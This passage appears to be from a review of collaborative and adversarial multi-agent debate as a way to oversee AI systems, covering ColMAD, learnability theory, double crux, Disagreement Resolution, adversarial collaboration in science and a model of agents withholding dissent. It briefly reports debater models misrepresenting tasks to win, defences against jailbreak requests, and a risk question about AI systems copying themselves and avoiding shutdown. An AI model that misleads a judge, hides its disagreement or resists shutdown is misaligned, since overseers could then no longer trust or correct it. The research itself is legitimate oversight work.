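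Their proof also compares a full transcript with a filtered copy of the same transcript, but agents that want to agree would write different messages from the start. They also state that collaboration is strictly better than competition whenever the messages carry any information. This is too strong, because a discussion lowers the error rate only if it sometimes changes the judge's verdict. The $+0.2$ message in the example carries information but leaves the verdict unchanged.

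The ordering therefore shows that competition alone does not guarantee improvement when the judge cannot check the messages, and that an ideal judge never benefits from losing an informative objection. It does not prove that collaborating models will beat competing ones, which is a question for experiments. Real judges, unlike ideal ones, can be talked out of a correct answer, so a bad debate can leave them worse off than no debate.

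### The ColMAD protocol

Chen and colleagues turned the theory into a protocol called ColMAD, short for Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate. It is meant to exploit differences in the mistakes that models make. They calculated that if a pair of models always chose the right answer when either had it, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member.

Two models first answer the question separately. If they give the same answer, the protocol accepts it without discussion. This saves computation, but nobody examines a mistake that both models make. If the answers differ, the models exchange messages for a set number of rounds, each looking for points the other missed. A judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. In the main experiments, the judge was the same model as the first debater.

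The prompt largely determines how the agents argue. Each agent must name two to four checks that would settle the question and apply them to both sides. It must support its claims with quotations, and a program marks every quotation that exactly matches the source text. The agent must also state its opponent's strongest correct point and one way its own argument could be wrong, which Chen and colleagues call self-auditing. Finally, it gives an answer and its confidence in that answer between 0 and 1.

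The protocol is less purely collaborative than the theory. Each agent still has an answer to defend, and the prompt describes the aim as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". In effect, the agents argue for opposite sides but are told to be fair.

### Results on RealMistake

The main test used RealMistake, a benchmark that involves deciding whether texts by older language models contain errors. Chen and colleagues mostly used 420 responses from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, divided equally among three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and judging whether factual questions were answerable.

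The detectors' F2 scores combine precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall (the share of erroneous responses that the detector flags).

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, so a detector with 60% precision and 80% recall scores 75, while one with those figures reversed scores 63. The table shows average scores over ten runs.

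| Agents (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. GPT-4o-mini and Llama are about equally good at this task, and together they scored 2.6 or 2.1 points higher than the better of the two did alone, depending on which one judged. Mistral Small is much weaker, with a solo score of 62.4. When paired with it, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.5 points lower than it did alone, while Llama scored 2.5 points higher.

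The lead over consensus-seeking discussion was only 0.6 to 2.6 points, though it was statistically significant for all four pairs. Both protocols led competitive debate by much more. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come from not making the agents compete, rather than from how they cooperate.

The scoring also makes these results hard to interpret. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contain an error, so a detector that flagged every response would have about 62% precision and 100% recall. Its F2 score would be about 89, higher than any average in the table. A protocol can therefore raise its score just by making the judge more likely to answer "error".

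The competitive protocol had the opposite problem. Its judges missed many errors, which F2 penalizes heavily. The gap between the protocols is less consistent on F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD led competitive debate by 16 points of F1 when GPT-4o-mini judged, but by less than 3 when Llama did. ColMAD's own F1 was about 76 in both cases, slightly below the score of about 77 that flagging everything would have earned.

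Other measurements avoid this problem because they are based on what the agents wrote. On questions where the two models initially disagreed, an independent rater found that ColMAD's transcripts had the largest share of supported claims and the competitive transcripts had the largest share of contradicted claims. Competitive debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims, while consensus-seeking agents tended to repeat each other. Whether the consensus-seeking agents settled on the right answer had little to do with which of them was right. These results fit the theory's account of how the payoffs go wrong.

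Chen and colleagues also checked whether the protocols found the same errors as human annotators. With Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics problems, ColMAD identified 44.1% of the mistakes involving a required integer format, compared with 38.2% for the better model, DeepSeek-R1, alone. It found 28.6% of the cases of missing content, compared with 14.3%. In the three remaining categories, it did no better than DeepSeek-R1. Competitive debate found none of the calculation errors, although DeepSeek-R1 alone found half of them.

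ColMAD's advantage might have come from its rule of skipping questions on which the debaters initially agreed, since competitive debaters discussed every question. In two further tests, competitive debate scored higher when it adopted this rule but stayed below ColMAD for every pair, even when ColMAD dropped the rule.

The other test removed quote checking, stated confidence and self-auditing from the prompt. In a single run with Llama and GPT-4o-mini, ColMAD's F2 fell only from 86.2 to 85.6. Consensus-seeking discussion scored 85.5 with the same pair in the main single-run comparison. These parts of the prompt therefore added little, at least for these models.

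Having two different models mattered more. When both agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, ColMAD averaged 80.9, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone, so a developer with only one good model would have done better without the discussion. Replacing the judge with a weaker model, Mistral 7B, lowered ColMAD's score to 74.4. Competitive debate did much worse in both cases, scoring 61.2 with the identical agents and 53.2 with the weaker judge.

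### Computing costs and other tasks

A discussion uses far more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives the single model the same budget. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Llama each answer repeatedly and took the most common answer. At about 14,700 tokens per question, enough for 14 answers, both models scored below ColMAD. Voting with answers from both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls. This suggests that the exchange helped in ways that extra attempts did not, although the comparison uses the same F2 score, which is biased towards flagging.

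The mathematics tests measured the accuracy of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, ColMAD scored 90.0% to 90.6%. Qwen alone scored 90.4% to 91.4% with the same number of calls, so collaboration brought no gain. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark being nearly solved, which leaves a partner little missing information to supply. The accuracy of competitive debate fell from 88.4% with four calls to 47.4% with eight.

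On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, ColMAD reached 20.0% with 16 calls, compared with 13.3% for Qwen alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so ColMAD solved six and Qwen alone solved four. With four calls, competitive debate solved five and ColMAD solved three. The sample is too small to rank the methods.

The largest gain came on a set of harmful requests, where ColMAD let at most 0.3% of the attacks succeed. The better of the two models, used alone, let through about 10% to 15%, depending on the number of calls.

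Most of these models were already old when the 2026 version of the work appeared. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models make different and usually subtler mistakes than a 2023 version of GPT-4. Better models might more faithfully follow the instruction to collaborate, but they might also leave a partner less to add. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### When agents must learn what convinces the judge

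The theory and experiments above assume the agents are fixed. But Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and agents in training have to learn from the judge's verdicts which answers are right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem mathematically.

In each round of Lechner and colleagues' model, one agent, the Proposer, receives a question and proposes an answer. It then exchanges arguments with a Responder, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports. The judge always reaches the right verdict if the Proposer defends the right answer with the right arguments. The agents don't know in advance which arguments those are and never see the correct answers. The researchers count the Proposer's wrong answers over $T$ rounds.

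In the cooperative setting, both agents want to keep this number low, and the Responder raises objections only to help find the truth. For this case, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, which depends on the range of judges the agents might face. They prove that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that agents can guarantee with a fixed, non-random strategy. If the dimension is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee a finite limit.

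In the oppositional setting, the Proposer wants the judge to accept its answer and the Responder wants the judge to reject it. Earlier theory measured each agent by how many rounds it lost. Lechner and colleagues show that this is a poor target for the Responder. If the Proposer always makes an unbeatable case, the Responder loses every round. Every Responder strategy therefore has the same worst case, and even a useless one counts as optimal.

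A single yes-or-no question with two possible arguments illustrates the danger. One argument settles the question, and the other, weaker one leaves the verdict up to the Responder. The Proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the Responder always goes along with the Proposer, the judge then accepts the wrong answer, and the Proposer repeats it forever. A Responder that always objects would force the Proposer to try something else, and the Proposer would make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

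Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents by regret, which ignores the rounds that the Responder could not have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two agents' regrets, so an oppositional debate is a reliable way to learn if both regrets are small.

Small regrets are not always possible, and a second example shows a gap between the settings. The example has one special question, for which the judge always announces the right answer regardless of the arguments, and infinitely many numbered questions, for which the answer is always no. For each numbered question, only one of two arguments withstands an objection, and the agents cannot predict which. Cooperative agents answer no to every numbered question and learn the answer to the special question the first time it comes up, so they make at most one mistake.

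An opposed Proposer tries to win each exchange. On new numbered questions, it can guess the right argument at most half the time, so its worst-case regret is $T/2$ whatever it does. A Proposer that also keeps guessing on the special question has the same worst-case regret, so it still counts as optimal, even though it gives the wrong answer about half the time if that question comes up in every round.

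The example does not prove Lechner and colleagues' claim that adversarial debaters cannot learn in such cases. A Proposer that remembered the judge's verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Like Chen and colleagues' ordering, the comparison is based on an outcome that is unfavourable to competition, though the incentives also allow others. The example does prove that minimising worst-case regret does not ensure learning, and that cooperation can avoid the problem if the agents really share the goal of being right.

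Cooperation gives little protection against a judge who makes mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner that sometimes receives wrong labels can bring its error rate close to the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can do much more harm when a learner learns from debate. For any number $d$, they construct a case in which cooperative agents make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. They also give a strategy that keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most $16kd$.

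In one example, cooperative agents with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge errs in a third of the rounds, the verdicts become as uninformative as coin flips, and the agents are wrong half the time. The results on faulty judges cover only cooperative agents, so they don't show whether opposing agents would do better or worse.

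## Finding the exact point of disagreement

Two agents that both aim for the right answer can still waste a discussion by repeating their conclusions. Several methods have them look for the crux of their disagreement instead. Most of these methods began as ways for people to handle disagreements.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2016) illustrates it with two people who disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim they disagree about, where either person would change their mind about uniforms if they changed their mind about that claim. The claim might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. One person believes this and so supports uniforms, while the other thinks it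 is too optimistic and so opposes them.

Sabien counts finding this claim as progress, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. Ideally, the claim is also easier to check than the original one. If it isn't, they can look for a crux of the crux, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

Some invented numbers for the bus lane example show how much can depend on one premise. Suppose A and B agree that the report is 90% likely to support the claim if the city took the 14-minute measurement before the roadworks, and 20% likely if the city took it during them. A is 90% sure that it was before, and B is 90% sure that it was during. Their probabilities that the report supports the claim are then

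$$P_A = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83, \qquad P_B = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

A answers yes and B answers no, although they disagree only about the date. When they find in the appendix that the city took its measurements during the roadworks, both change their estimates to 20%.

One reader of Sabien's post objected that a crux must be logically equivalent to the original claim and therefore cannot explain anything. But the equivalence depends on what the two people already believe, such as A and B's shared view of how roadworks affect buses. The crux is still useful because a date is much easier to check than the effect of a bus lane.

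Sabien also argues that the incentives in an ordinary dispute lead people to guess what the other side's view rests on and attack that, while hiding the weak points of their own view. They would save effort by saying openly what would change their minds, since they know this better than anyone else.

The evidence that double crux works is mostly anecdotal. Sabien admits that the instructors had not fully worked out how to find cruxes. According to the forum post *Training Regime Day 9*, they reported always finding a double crux when they looked for one, but it sometimes took more than five hours. One reader of Sabien's post suspected that the crux itself matters less than giving people something to do other than try to win.

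### Disagreement Resolution between language models

Jiang and colleagues drew on double crux and on research into human mediation to design a protocol called Disagreement Resolution. From mediation they took the ideas of acknowledging what is right in the other side's argument and narrowing the dispute gradually. No mediator takes part, so the agents' instructions have to do this work. The protocol has five steps:

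1. Two agents answer a question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the other's reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, it compares the two sides and decides whether its own argument is stronger, the other agent's is, or neither is convincing.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other agent's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. If the agents still disagree, they repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to five turns.
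5. A judge reads the final positions and gives a verdict. It can overrule the agents even if they agree.

In the protocol's formal description, each agent identifies a crux, but the prompts only instruct the agents to list their conflicts, not to work out which one would change their answer. The agents also have no document to consult, so examining the evidence means checking each other's reasoning.

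In one published transcript, the agents' dispute depends on a single premise. The puzzle is to combine 3, 3, 7 and 7 to make 24, using each number exactly once. The agents must choose the correct intermediate result from a list. GPT-4o chose 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7.

GPT-4o relied on the false premise that $3 \times 7 + 3 = 24$ is a valid solution, which would make fractions unnecessary. That expression leaves one 7 unused. Claude's solution, $(3 + 3/7) \times 7 = 24$, uses all four numbers and has 3/7 as an intermediate result.

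| Turn | GPT-4o's answer | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

In the first turn, each agent found the other's reasoning better, so they swapped answers. In the second turn they swapped back. Claude pointed out the unused 7 only in the third turn, and GPT-4o changed its answer in that same turn, before it could read the objection. If Claude had also switched, they would have swapped a third time. GPT-4o changed its answer in all three turns and reported high confidence each time.

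The same two models also debated this question. Claude raised the unused number in the fourth round, and the judge relied on it to reach the right verdict. Competing agents can therefore find a crux too, at least when exposing it helps one of them win.

### How well Disagreement Resolution worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on expert-level multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. For each pair, they kept only questions on which exactly one agent was right at the start, which left 620. The non-expert judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

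They compared the protocol with debate and with double consultancy, in which each agent argues for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
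| Stronger agent's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of agents, benchmark and judge. Eight of these leads were statistically significant, and neither of debate's two leads was.

The questions were far too hard for the judges, who scored 19.6% without help. Debate raised their score to 49.2%, but one of the two debaters was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by choosing between them at random. On average, the judges gained nothing from the arguments themselves, and on Humanity's Last Exam they scored below chance in all four combinations.

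Debate was therefore a weak baseline in this experiment, and double consultancy beat it as well. The debaters also used the first argument they generated, although selecting arguments for persuasiveness had helped in Khan and colleagues' experiments. An overseer who knew which agent was stronger and always took its first answer would have scored 64.6%, higher than any protocol's overall score.

A further test suggests that the agents did more than defer to the stronger partner. Jiang and colleagues narrowed the questions to a set on which each agent was right about half the time, so always trusting one agent would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored 59% and debate 42%. Disagreement Resolution scored between 66% and 77% on GPQA but only 34% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, so on the hardest questions the exchange led to the wrong answer about as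 often as the right one, or more often.

The judges had almost no influence on these results. The agents agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method still works when the judge is weak. But it also means that the judge fails to catch agreement on wrong answers, and such agreement caused most of the protocol's errors. The 62.1% mainly measures how often two models can find the right answer between themselves.

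The agents' confidence would not have helped the judge much either. The researchers converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, and calculated the squared error (lower is better). The agents scored about 0.1 when their answer was right and 0.5 when it was wrong. An agent that always reported high confidence would get almost the same scores, 0.06 and 0.56. Across all answers, the four agents averaged between 0.24 and 0.27, while reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

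These scores also undermine a theoretical guarantee from Jiang and colleagues, who argue that if neither agent's final score is above $\beta$, both agents have the right answer with probability at least $1 - 8\beta$. This bound guarantees nothing once $\beta$ reaches 0.125. The proof also has a gap, because under its definition of the score, an agent that is certain of the wrong answer and chooses it gets a perfect score.

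Telling one agent to seek its partner's approval, or to avoid seeking it, changed the number of right answers on 126 GPQA questions by at most one. The strength of the judge mattered more for the comparison with debate. With GPT-4o and Claude as the agents, Disagreement Resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups of judges.

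None of these tests let the agents change their answers without listing their conflicts first, so they don't show whether looking for the point of disagreement helps or whether letting agents concede is enough. Sabien's reader had much the same doubt about double crux. The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' ColMAD protocol, which also has agents look for the checks that would settle a question.

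### Adversarial collaboration in science

Scientists who disagree can run an experiment as well as compare arguments. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the experiment together and say in advance which results would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method, and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is a well-documented example. An *Erratum* (2001) noted that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar, although Mellers and her colleagues had believed the method was new.

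Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a well-known puzzle. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. One group estimates how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and another estimates how many are "bank tellers and feminists". There cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, but the second group often gives the larger number. Kahneman thought that people judge by how well Linda fits a stereotype. Hertwig thought that some people take "and" to include everyone who is a bank teller or a feminist.

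Hertwig and Kahneman found a test on which they predicted different results. Hertwig expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman expected it to remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each opponent could propose one more experiment after the first, and they varied how many unrelated items, such as "high school teachers", participants also had to estimate.

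| Experiment | Unrelated items | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 (Kahneman's) | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first and third experiments supported Kahneman, and the second supported Hertwig. Nobody had predicted that the unrelated items would decide the result. Kahneman concluded that comparing several items encourages people to think in stereotypes, while a single item makes them read more carefully. Hertwig noted that the extra items in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the one for feminist bank tellers. He concluded that researchers could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the right items.

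The opponents did not reach agreement, as they write in the paper's opening paragraph. But Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people can sometimes override the stereotype. They also discovered an effect that neither theory had predicted, and Kahneman proposed new experiments to test his explanation of it. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work and found no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021).

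Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman drew up rules based on their experience. The arbiter should record each side's predictions, including how it would interpret unwelcome results, so that nobody can later misremember them. The opponents should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.

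A partial result like theirs is typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Few projects produced a clear winner, and scholars rarely gave up their theories, though many came to understand the problem in more detail. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 13 projects were finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is. *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, describing the projects as rare and noting that opponents often agree only that more research is necessary.

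Language models may make these projects easier to set up. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models helped to identify the central disagreements in a dispute by listing the competing claims, and they also drafted experiments. The dispute was about whether people's overestimates of the share of minority faces in a display are larger when the faces belong to minorities in their own community. Researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, which showed that they are. Afterwards, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison without AI, so the models' contribution is unknown.

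### Formal inquiry dialogues

Sabien's technique and the scientists' rules leave a lot to the participants' judgement. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose formal rules for dialogues in which people and AI systems reason together. An argument consists of premises and a claim, and other arguments can attack it. An attack succeeds unless the participants prefer the argument under attack. A defeated argument can recover if someone defeats its attacker.

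Under these rules, A could attack its own argument in the bus example by reporting the date in the appendix. A's claim that the lane made buses faster would then fail unless someone answered the objection.

Agents could also build one argument together. If A knew only when the city took the measurement and B knew only when the roadworks happened, neither could make this objection alone.

The rules also help uncover hidden premises. In one of the proposal's examples, an AI assistant suggests holidays in Dubai and Miami, and the user prefers Miami because of unethical labour practices in Dubai. If the user stated this without evidence, the assistant could ask why, and the objection would not count until someone supplied a source. The assistant could also point out contradictions. A user who opposes abortion because all humans have a right to life, but supports the death penalty, would have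 to qualify that principle.

The goal is a dialogue that establishes a claim if and only if the claim follows from the participants' pooled beliefs. Participants would have to be honest and contribute every relevant argument. Even then, a false belief that nobody questions can lead to a false conclusion.

Much of this is still to be worked out. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found few formal models of inquiry, since most research has been about persuasion. Other researchers had built separate systems for arguments with missing premises and for reasoning about preferences, but nobody had combined them. The field also lacked both a formal account of how people should revise their beliefs after a contradiction and a strategy for choosing the next question. In 2024, language models still confused similar types of argument and had trouble identifying which question an argument answered. The proposal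 includes no experiment, so it isn't clear whether formal rules would work better than telling current models to look for a crux.

### When there is no crux

A disagreement may rest on many small differences instead of one large one. Suppose two agents weigh ten independent considerations. One agent thinks each slightly favours yes, adding 0.2 to the log-odds of yes, and the other thinks each slightly favours no, subtracting 0.2. Their totals are $+2$ and $-2$, which give yes a probability of 88% and 12%. If the second agent concedes one point, its probability rises only to 17%. It would have to concede at least five points before it stopped leaning towards no.

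Sabien's post allows for cases like this. If each person has about eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, Sabien suggests that they say so and continue as best they can. Several premises can also form a single crux, but the participants have to examine all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which participants looked for cruxes and found only weak ones. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Half were concerned about the risk, and half, mainly forecasters with strong track records, were sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who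 lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public and political attention to the risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

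Even a very informative question may not bring two sides closer. The institute illustrates such a question with a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, who each consider an event they give a 20% chance. Suppose both consider the same event. If it happens, the concerned person moves to 6.2% and the sceptic to 3.4%, so they nearly agree. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.4%, further apart than before. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 24 points. A good crux usually has to be something the two sides also disagree about, like the date in the bus example.

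The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. Progress in making AI systems safe mattered most to the concerned group, whereas the sceptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful behaviour. These differences reflected broader disagreements, such as over how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The institute adds that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

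The project still showed that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, because the participants had worked hard and could summarise each other's arguments well. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Disputes about values may have no crux for a different reason. One of Sabien's readers objected that the question about uniforms has no objectively true answer, because it depends on what "should" means. Another replied that people can turn "should" into more specific claims, for example about bullying. This works only to the extent that the dispute is about consequences. It would not settle the disagreement between the shopkeeper and the commuter, who weigh parking and travel time differently.

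## When discussion among AI agents beats a vote

Searching for a crux takes several rounds of messages, whereas majority voting takes one answer from each agent. Discussion is worth the extra computation only if it is more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. Studies differ on how often this happens. A model published in September 2026 explains part of the difference by how often agents hide that they disagree with the majority.

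### What a vote already achieves

Voting works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five agents each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each agent's chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Discussion can therefore help most when the majority of agents start out wrong.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks and then discussed them for two, three or five rounds. Agents read all the other answers in one design and only some of them in another. In the third, a central agent combined the answers. The table shows average accuracy.

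| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine discussion set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The vote had a higher average than every discussion set-up for both models. With Qwen, the vote's lead over the best set-up came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%.

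Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. An agent with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three will be right and two wrong. Adding these makes the tally six to four, which is still 60%. Chance can raise or lower this percentage in a particular group, but the average across groups stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

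A vote counts agents' answers but not the arguments behind them. If correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones, discussion tends to move agents toward correct answers, and Choi and colleagues got better results when they gave correct answers more influence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts their theory with that of Hu and colleagues, who treat discussion as inference about hidden concepts behind the answers and prove that it can beat a vote under certain conditions.

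### Facts that only one agent knows

A vote helps little when the evidence everyone shares points to the wrong answer. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that each member holds alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

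In one task, four agents choose one of three places to go for safety. All of them know that West City and East Town have shelter or supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, but nobody tells them that their facts differ. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway.

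Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Individual accuracy before discussion was between 8% and 22%, so discussion helped on average, but much less than it could have. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points and reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing.

Human groups also have trouble pooling what their members know. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of human studies, which found that groups talk substantially more about facts they share than about facts that only one member knows.

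The agents' main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Adding an agent that only summarised the discussion raised accuracy less, to 24.1% and 71.3%. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was not enough either. They scored 46.7% on the three tasks that the human groups had tried. Longer discussions did not solve the problem, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

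A short fixed procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the best evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7% without telling the agents that they held different facts. A moderator could ask for the same things during a discussion.

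If a designer can put all the facts into one prompt, a single agent is usually a better choice than a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. One theoretical reason is that messages between agents can lose information about the source material but cannot add any.

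### A model of withheld dissent

Agents can also keep their disagreement to themselves. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model from four behaviours reported in earlier studies. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong.

| Behaviour | Symbol | Example value |
|---|---|---|
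| An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway (withholding) | $c$ | 0.3 or 0.8 |
| After withholding, it also adopts that answer privately (internalisation) | $a$ | 0.5 |
| An agent that states its own belief reconsiders it when everyone it can see disagrees | $\rho$ | 1 |
| Reconsidering leads it to the right answer | $r$ | 0.8 |

If only some of the visible answers disagree with an agent's own, the agent reconsiders with probability $\rho$ times the share that disagree. For example, an agent that sees one dissenting answer among three reconsiders with probability $\rho/3$.

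The model's main result concerns a large team in which almost everyone is wrong. Suppose one agent is right. With probability $c$ it withholds its answer, in which case it keeps its correct belief with probability $1-a$. With probability $1-c$ it speaks up, and because every agent it can see disagrees, it abandons the right answer with probability $\rho(1-r)$.

Speaking up also affects others. If each agent sees $q$ others, about $q$ agents see the correct statement, and each of them reconsiders with probability $\rho/q$. On average, the statement therefore wins over $\rho r$ agents. Adding these effects gives the factor by which the correct minority changes in each round:

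$$\Lambda(c) = c(1-a) + (1-c)\left[1 - \rho(1-r) + \rho r\right] = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

The symbol $\gamma$ stands for net correction, the rate at which reconsidering leads to the right answer minus the rate at which it leads away from it. The minority grows when $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that the gain from voiced dissent, $(1-c)\gamma$, is larger than the loss from internalisation, $ca$. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate

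$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

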